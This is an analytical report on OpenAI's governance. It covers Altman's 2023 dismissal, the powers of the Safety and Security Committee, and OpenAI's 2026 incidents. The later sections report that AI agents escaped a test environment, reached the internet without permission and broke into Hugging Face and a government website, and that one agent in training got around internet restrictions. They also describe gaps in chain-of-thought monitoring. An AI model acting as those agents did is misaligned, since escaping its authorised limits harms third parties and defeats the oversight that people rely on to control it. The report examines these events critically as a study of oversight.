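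Besides accusing Altman of withholding information from the board, Toner said he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions". This is her most serious claim, because the board was responsible for a safety mission, but outsiders can hardly check it without records of what Altman told a handful of directors.

Sutskever's memo contained a more specific accusation about the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), through which OpenAI and Microsoft jointly reviewed models before release. In a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting to Murati what Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, thought about the DSB. The dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of OpenAI's main model. If Altman invented a colleague's opinion to get a model past a required review, that would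 be a clear case of unilateral drift.

Sutskever's testimony doesn't establish that Altman did. All the screenshots in that section came from Murati, and Sutskever never spoke to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but only second-hand, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". But he did not withdraw the accusation, and Murati knew first-hand what Altman had told her.

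Other parts of the memo have the same weakness. Sutskever repeated a claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. The memo named people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever doesn't know whether they interviewed them. The three independent directors had also heard directly from several executives, so the memo was not their only evidence. But when they dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, some of their written evidence was hearsay that they could have checked.

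### The WilmerHale review

The new board formed a special committee to investigate, and Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents between December 2023 and March 2024. On 8 March OpenAI announced that the review had found a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman.

WilmerHale criticised the directors for acting on "an abridged timeframe", according to OpenAI, without giving key stakeholders advance notice, making a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to respond. But the firm found that the dismissal was within the board's broad discretion. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith and had not foreseen some of the instability that followed.

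OpenAI put the most emphasis on the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. This finding matters less than it appears to, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for loss of confidence, without proving misconduct that requires dismissal.

WilmerHale also concluded that the decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). This seems to contradict Toner, but both accounts could be true, because directors can distrust what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous. OpenAI published no finding on whether Altman's statements to the board were accurate, which would be needed to settle the matter. It released a summary but not the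 firm's report. When lawyers asked Sutskever about the integrity of the investigation, he said he was too far removed from it to judge.

### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit's mission, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled (Ruwitch, 2026). OpenAI called the suit an attempt by Musk, who owned the rival AI company xAI, to sabotage a competitor. Altman testified that Musk had himself sought control of OpenAI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

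The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims the same day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The claim against Microsoft failed too, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

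The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, or settle anything about the events of November 2023. The deadlines depended on when Musk's alleged injuries occurred, with cut-off dates from August 2021 to August 2022 (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026), all before ChatGPT's launch. Musk objected that the judge and jury never ruled on the merits and said he would appeal (Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*).

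The suit did put the directors' accusations on the record under oath, where Altman's lawyers could challenge them. But it took a wealthy donor with a rival business to bring this about, more than two years after the board had lost.

### Bad execution, or a power the board could not use

In a 2024 article in *The Economist*, which *Time* quotes, Toner and McCauley concluded that no company can be trusted to govern itself. They praised sincere private efforts to develop AI responsibly, but argued that self-regulation would be unenforceable without external oversight, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". They wanted governments to take an active role.

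The technology journalist Kara Swisher thought the old board had no legitimate reason to question Altman's candour and called it "a clod of a board", according to *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. Marcus replied that every later disclosure had supported the board's suspicions. That answers Swisher on the reasons for the dismissal, but the directors could still have handled it badly. Sutskever, who voted with them, testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

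Considerable evidence supports the charge that the board handled the dismissal badly. The directors accused a popular chief executive of a lack of candour and then could not give his staff an example. Toner's account of ChatGPT's launch would have been a suitable one, and sharing it would not have exposed anyone who had complained in confidence. The directors also relied on an interim successor whom they had told of the decision only the evening before, and within two days she was working to bring Altman back.

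Murati and Sutskever already knew the board's reasons, yet both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, which suggests that the board's silence was not the main problem. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in the memo, and Sutskever had compiled them and argued for dismissal. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity and that he signed to try to save the company from destruction. Their signatures are the best evidence that the board's legal power was hard to use whatever it said in public. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the revolt was already under way when they signed, and a better explanation on the Friday might have kept it smaller.

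The revolt also depended on things the board did not control. Employees held equity whose value depended on investors' confidence. Microsoft could offer them jobs, money and computers, and it already had access to the weights of at least one OpenAI model. The directors could refuse to rehire Altman but could not make employees stay. If most had left, the board would still have controlled the nonprofit, but with few people to carry out its mission.

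The board's secrecy came partly from its weak position. The directors did not consult Microsoft or senior staff because they feared that Altman would hear of it and rally both against them. He did so within days of being dismissed, which suggests they were right. They could still have prepared in ways that carried little risk of a leak, such as writing a fuller statement of their reasons and deciding what they would do if employees threatened to leave.

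The board probably gave way because OpenAI depended on its staff and on outside capital, and did so quickly because it was poorly prepared. A better-prepared board might have won time to negotiate, perhaps for an independent inquiry before Altman returned or for more of its own members to stay. It would have been much less likely to keep him out while Microsoft and most of the staff wanted him back.

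This supports part of Toner and McCauley's case. OpenAI had already removed the legal duty to investors, but financial pressure still reached the board through employees and a supplier. A government regulator would be better placed to resist such pressure, because a company's employees cannot block a regulator's decisions by threatening to resign. The regulator would still need reliable information from inside the company, which OpenAI's directors had struggled to get. OpenAI has since given a board committee the narrower power to hold back a model release.

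## The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after dismissing and reinstating Altman. At first the committee could only give advice, and Altman was a member. By October 2025 he had left, and OpenAI had promised two state attorneys general that the committee could halt the release of any model.

### From giving advice to halting releases

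OpenAI (2024) had just begun training a new frontier model when it announced the committee. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Altman, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five managers also joined, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security, so several members would be reviewing their own work. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, followed by recommendations to the full board. Morris (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman had dismantled OpenAI's AI safety team only weeks earlier.

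After the 90 days, OpenAI rebuilt the committee. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024), published that September, called it "an independent Board oversight committee". The new chair was Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined the board in August. D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June, stayed. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman had left, and OpenAI's list of members no longer included any employee.

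The committee also gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI wrote that the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", which left unclear whether it could act alone. By February 2025, OpenAI was attributing the authority to the committee itself. The directors granted the committee its powers in a written resolution dated 15 September 2024. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish that resolution, because outsiders know its contents only from short quotations and summaries.

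### The Foundation and the company

OpenAI was meanwhile trying to replace its capped-profit company with one whose investors could earn unlimited returns. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, intervened. Both could do so because attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit that holds charitable assets in California. Jennings's office represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity".

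OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October 2025, leaving two organisations with separate boards. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC ("the company" below). The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, worth $130 billion, while Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have diluted the Foundation's stake to about 22 per cent, though the stake was then worth some $190 billion.

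The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, regardless of the size of that stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", so someone else may hold it too. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with narrow exceptions, create new shares that carry votes for directors. The Foundation has these rights as long as it keeps its Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give up those shares.

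### The terms that bear on safety

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the company's mission and to disregard "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance profit against other interests. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) ranks this requirement first among the twenty concessions that the attorneys general obtained.

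Suppose that delaying a model by a month would cost the company $2 billion in sales. Under the rule, the directors could not weigh the loss to investors. But executives could still argue that the delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead, or leave OpenAI with less money for safety research, since both arguments concern the mission. The rule also binds the company's board, whereas the chief executive usually approves releases as a manager.

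The attorneys general kept the committee at the Foundation, outside the company it oversees. The committee can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". An executive therefore can't overturn its decision by showing that a model passed every test in the *Preparedness Framework*. The framework describes a much narrower role for the committee, mostly receiving reports and reviewing decisions.

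The California Attorney General's memorandum also requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, "consistent with current practice". If this means that a release needs the committee's approval, a model stays unreleased while the committee waits for information. If it means only that the committee may object, the model is released unless the committee acts in time. OpenAI has not published the contract, but Kolter partly described the practice when he testified in Musk's suit in May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its questions before a "final review" had delayed a model. The questions probably had that effect because the company was waiting for the committee, though the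 contract might not require it to wait.

The committee's power before a release is also unclear. Its oversight covers model development as well as deployment, so the approval right may extend to training and testing, but halting a release is the only drastic step that either attorney general spelled out. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. That gap became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation and there was no release for the committee to halt.

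The memorandum probably allows the Foundation's board to narrow the committee's powers after giving Bonta advance notice. Under the memorandum, the committee "will continue to have" its authority to halt releases, but the next sentence requires the Foundation to notify him before making material changes to that authority. He could still argue that a large cut would break the agreement. The memorandum sets no minimum period for this notice, whereas the Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material reduction of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

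### Who decides on a release

The *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, before the company had a separate board, so it describes only part of the chain of authority. The restructuring terms and Delaware law determine the rest.

| Body | What it can do about a release | Where the power comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards | *Preparedness Framework* |
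| Chief executive | Accept or reject the advice, and accept any remaining risk | *Preparedness Framework* |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Require safeguards or halt the release | The nonprofit board's 2024 resolution and the attorneys general's terms |
| The company's board | Overrule or dismiss the chief executive | Delaware law |
| The Foundation's board | Replace the company's directors | Class N shares |

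This process is weakest between the chief executive and the committee, because the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the committee what advice he has rejected. OpenAI promised in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, but they could keep that promise without mentioning advice he had rejected.

OpenAI also promised in 2024 to write an integrated safety framework for model launches and submit it to the committee for approval. But under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive decides on changes to the framework. The committee might still be able to block a weaker version if its approval right covers policies as well as individual models.

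The framework's replacement could close these gaps. OpenAI reported in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026 that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, OpenAI still wrote only that its risk determinations "may" go to the SAG and the SSC, which doesn't commit managers to taking any particular decision to either body.

### Directors who sit on both boards

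In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and everyone except Kolter also sat on the company's board. These nine included D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, the other three people OpenAI had named to the committee in 2024. The attorneys general had given the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on its board. On 9 September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the committee. His appointment meets the requirement as long as he stays off the company's board.

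Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Route Fifty reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked for details of the safeguards for the Foundation's independence. Kolter's testimony partly counters Weissman's claim, since he said that the committee had delayed models and that nobody had pushed back.

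OpenAI can make a reasonable case for some overlap. Directors who sit on the company's board hear its plans early, which the directors of 2023 often did not. On safety, the mission-only rule also gives them the same duty in both roles, and the memorandum requires annual training on that duty. But a director who has supported a launch date at the company would have to reverse her position to halt the launch at the Foundation. Altman also sits on the Foundation's board, which has authority over the committee that reviews his decisions. Two directors from outside the company's board can bring an independent view to the committee, but they can't outvote the rest of the Foundation's board on changes to the committee.

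Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten who had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company Quora is a major customer through its chatbot platform, Poe.

On 21 July 2026, the same day it disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced the appointment of two bank executives to both boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers. A month later OpenAI's finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report that Not For Private Gain cites. Experience running large, regulated companies is useful before a listing, so the appointments make business sense. But OpenAI could have met the attorneys general's requirement by appointing either of them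 to the Foundation's board alone.

OpenAI agreed that most of the company's directors would be independent, and on a narrow reading they are. Under the memorandum, employees and managers don't count as independent, and Altman is the only director in either group. The memorandum also excludes directors with relationships that could compromise their judgment, but it lets the company's board decide which relationships those are, so the directors decide whether their own business ties matter.

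Critics have also objected that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing no longer includes the word "safely". Fortune reported in February 2026, in an article that Not For Private Gain cites, that OpenAI had changed the statement six times in nine years and dropped the word when it restructured. The mission's wording matters more at OpenAI than elsewhere because the mission is the only thing directors may consider on safety. But the tax filing doesn't set the legal mission, so the edit did not reduce the directors' duties, though it may show something about OpenAI's priorities. Under the memorandum, the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation stays in force, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes it as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology. Not For Private Gain itself found no change to the mission since the restructuring.

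### Information, staff and the cost of a halt

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever its directors receive. This is an improvement on 2023, when directors relied largely on Altman and their personal contacts for information. But he still receives only what managers choose to send to the board.

The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. As of September 2026, the Foundation also had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's suit that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have been speaking loosely rather than denying the committee's role, but it is still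 a strange way to describe the body that can halt the company's releases.

The committee's main weakness is that it depends on managers for information, and the Foundation has the means to fix this. The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models and research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could ask for a few evaluators who report to the committee and can inspect raw test results, or hire its own with a tiny fraction of its wealth. This would help the committee more than any further legal power, because its authority over releases is already broad.

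A delay is also a far more usable sanction than dismissing Altman was, and by Kolter's account the committee has used it without a fight. But those delays are weak evidence of what would happen if the committee blocked OpenAI's most important product indefinitely. Employees, investors and the Foundation, whose grants depend largely on the value of its shares, would all lose money. The mission-only rule forbids the directors to weigh that loss, but they will certainly know about it, and after a listing they would see it in the share price the same day.

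### What the attorneys general can do about a breach

Bonta can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction OpenAI has accepted. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring on condition that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his rights, so he could try to reopen the matter if OpenAI misled him. In Delaware, Jennings can act for the nonprofit's beneficiaries if its directors neglect their duties.

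The memorandum sets no penalties for a breach. A judge would have to choose a remedy, most plausibly an order to comply, such as by appointing the missing director or restoring the committee's authority. It would be harder to prove that directors had secretly weighed profit in a safety decision, because they could almost always describe their reasons in terms of the mission. California can also seek up to $1 million per violation if OpenAI breaks the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published to comply with the state's frontier AI law. Not For Private Gain considers that document weaker than the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) answers that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires.

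The attorneys general also need to find out about a breach. Bonta's office can meet senior company managers every quarter and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The memorandum does not provide for regular meetings with the SSC, whose members would be best placed to tell him if the company was ignoring them. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, but the memorandum does not require the report to describe the SSC's work.

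Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

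## OpenAI's committee during the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Over the next few months OpenAI paused training twice, released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, held back the successor and dismissed three safety researchers. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could have halted any release in that time. But most of what outsiders know comes from company announcements, so it is hard to tell whether the committee was directing the executives or only listening to them.

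The committee also keeps its work confidential. In a November 2025 Associated Press interview, carried by The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release. Six months later he testified in Musk's suit that the committee had formally requested two delays. A lack of public signs that the committee acted is therefore only weak evidence that it did nothing.

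### Safety staff move into the research division

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety work, announced his departure days before the break-in. Saachi Jain would replace him temporarily, and the safety department would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to an internal memo described in *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier, during model development, product design and launch planning.

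That argument is reasonable, because a safety objection raised in the week of a launch is hard to act on. But the people who judge whether a model is safe enough now report to a manager who is also responsible for research, and the SSC gets most of its information through that line of management.

The merger looks like an ordinary management decision, though it is unclear whether the committee's approval right covers reorganising the safety staff.

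### The decisions before and after the break-in

Staff well below the board made the choices that mattered most before the attack. OpenAI reconstructed those choices in two documents dated 26 August 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a test of hacking skills. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal server. Staff closed the gaps they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

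Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it a day later.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the server failure in early July did not understand what the message board meant, although colleagues had seen it in use in May. It conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The warning seems to have stopped several levels below the directors, and nobody in OpenAI's account overrode a safety objection or hid a warning from them. Not For Private Gain notes that outsiders do not know whether the SSC heard about the earlier escapes, and has asked OpenAI to disclose this.

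One earlier choice does raise the question of drift. In March 2026 OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring the AI agents it uses internally, but it later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the tests in this incident. The company had also switched off the safeguards it uses in released products to measure what the models could do without them. That aim can justify switching off a model's refusals, but it gives little reason not to monitor the model. If the committee believed that OpenAI monitored its internal agents and nobody told it about this exception, practice had moved away from policy without the committee's knowledge.

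OpenAI began to mention the committee in its statements once the attack was public. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the SSC on new controls, which were slowing its research, and on their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson said the company was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI added that it would go over the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). These updates describe briefings and oversight but record no decision by the committee. The committee may have demanded the stricter controls, or managers may have chosen them and told the committee afterwards.

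On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board the SSC belongs to. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that every major AI developer faces it. No court has tested the allegations. If the case goes ahead, Bonta can demand the committee's minutes and briefing papers, which would show what its members knew in June.

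### Training pauses, Astra and the model OpenAI held back

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was also on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many other projects involving Astra or hacking skills remained paused until they met a stricter security standard. The largest run restarted on 28 August.

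By pausing, the executives gave up weeks of training in a race with competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required part of the pause under its rule for models at the "Critical" level, so to that extent the company kept a commitment that put it at a disadvantage.

OpenAI did less well on another part of the same document. It had intended to update the framework with written safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, but it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September without having done so. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need". OpenAI had announced a rewrite by then, but the update was meant to come before the classification. If the SSC knew about the missing update and agreed to go ahead, this was close to an authorised revision, but if executives decided alone that the new safeguards were good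 enough, it was drift, even if they were right.

OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Kolter had described a "final review" of models in his testimony, so the committee probably reviewed Astra too. It evidently let the release proceed.

The committee had at least one hard question to consider, about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra. OpenAI relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, to catch misbehaviour. Astra was rumoured to use a technique that made it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor in this way. The three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed referred in a letter to "the drop in CoT monitorability in Astra-class models", which supports the rumour that Astra was harder to monitor but doesn't establish the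 cause. A director who could consider only the mission would want to know how large the drop was and what OpenAI had done to make up for it.

The second pause came after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work with its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks.

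In November OpenAI described pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra as steps it takes "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". It is unclear from the "we" whether executives acted on their own judgment, acted because they expected the committee to object, or were ordered to by the committee. The immediate result for the public is the same in all three cases, but the difference matters for the next model, because executives who hold back a release voluntarily can also stop doing so. Only a case in which executives wanted to release a model and the SSC refused would show whether the committee can make them wait.

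OpenAI also had to decide when to tell the victims of other break-ins. Its agents had hacked an Australian government website, according to ITPro. Reuters reported, in an article carried by Hindustan Times (*California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*), that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". A deadline for telling the SSC about every break-in would also help. Someone outside management could then ask why a foreign government had not yet been told that an AI agent had been in its systems.

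### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano was appointed to the Foundation's board and the SSC six days after Astra's release began. He had led OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to the method of training models on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government.

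He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Like Kolter, he can therefore hear executives explain their plans to the company's directors without taking part in commercial decisions that he may later have to review.

Christiano is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The Foundation wrote that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal appears to apply only to his government work, since it would otherwise exclude him from almost everything the committee does.

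Christiano wrote that AI developers in general, "including OpenAI", were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, but described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He worries most that AI systems could soon do AI research themselves and advance AI faster than anyone can make it safe. He thinks acceptable safety will take national and international coordination, but that developers can do a lot on their own, including slowing down where necessary.

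A director who believes this has a strong reason to hold back a dangerous model, and the mission-only rule allows him to act on it. He also has the expertise to question a technical report without a manager's help. But he has only one vote on the committee, which had four members in November 2025.

Christiano added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can hardly judge the SSC that way while its proceedings stay confidential. OpenAI could publish how often the committee asked for a delay, and on what grounds, without revealing anything a competitor could use.

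### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

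A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. They said they were writing to these bodies because the bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him orally it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and had given him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

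Balesni recalled being told in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denies leaking any. He had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. In the letter, the three wrote that he did this "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

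Wang's case involved an executive's email inbox, which OpenAI had let her access for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking information about Astra to the press. They also mentioned rumours about "a shared board-level memo", which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

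OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an internal investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They insisted that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for doing so. The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. It gave no specifics, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

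Outsiders can't settle this on the published evidence. An employer has a legitimate interest in who reads an executive's email or passes on a board paper, and many employers would refuse to discuss such a case in public. The researchers have an interest in their own version, but they made detailed claims that OpenAI could have contradicted and mostly did not. In OpenAI's favour, 394 of its employees had also signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and so many would probably not have signed if the company punished all open concern about safety. But a company that tolerates petitions may be much less tolerant of employees who share evidence with outsiders.

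The SSC, unlike the public, could read the investigation file and interview both sides, and it may have done so privately. But the public answer to a letter addressed to the committee came from the managers' side of the dispute. A statement from the committee that it had examined the file and found the dismissals justified would have carried more weight than the research leaders' own assurance.

Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of letting them do so. He helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he is not a neutral observer. Another employee, David Robinson, resigned after overseeing the safety reports for twelve major launches. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's "culture is broken", as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reported. He objected to the company's habit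 of releasing systems and fixing problems afterwards, which he thinks "guarantees periodic failures".

### Why directors need staff who can reach them

If Kolter had asked OpenAI's senior security managers in June whether agents were escaping from their test environments, they might honestly have said no. The leaders who handled the July outage still did not know what a team elsewhere in the company had seen in May. Boards usually worry that executives will hide bad news, but a committee that talks only to senior managers will also miss news that hasn't reached them. To find out in time, Kolter would have needed to hear from someone on the team that had seen the message board, or from someone with access to the same records.

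Staff can also tell directors what to ask for. A director who does not know that a model's reasoning is becoming harder to read will not ask for measurements of it. Korbak had worked on the cause of that problem and could have explained in ten minutes which number in a long report mattered.

For this to work, employees need to know which director to contact and what they may send, and to believe that management won't dismiss them for it. The October dismissals damaged that belief, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Balesni says that he dealt with board members with the support of senior colleagues. If that contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI punished the kind of contact its committee depends on. Even if it did not, his former colleagues cannot know that, because the company has not explained what was and was not allowed. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with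 outside safety organisations, and employees need the same clarity about contact with directors.

As a modest protection, the SSC, or a lawyer it appoints, could review any dismissal of safety staff for mishandling information before it takes effect. The burden on OpenAI would be small, since managers could still suspend someone's access the same day if they feared a leak, and a justified dismissal would be delayed by only a week or two.

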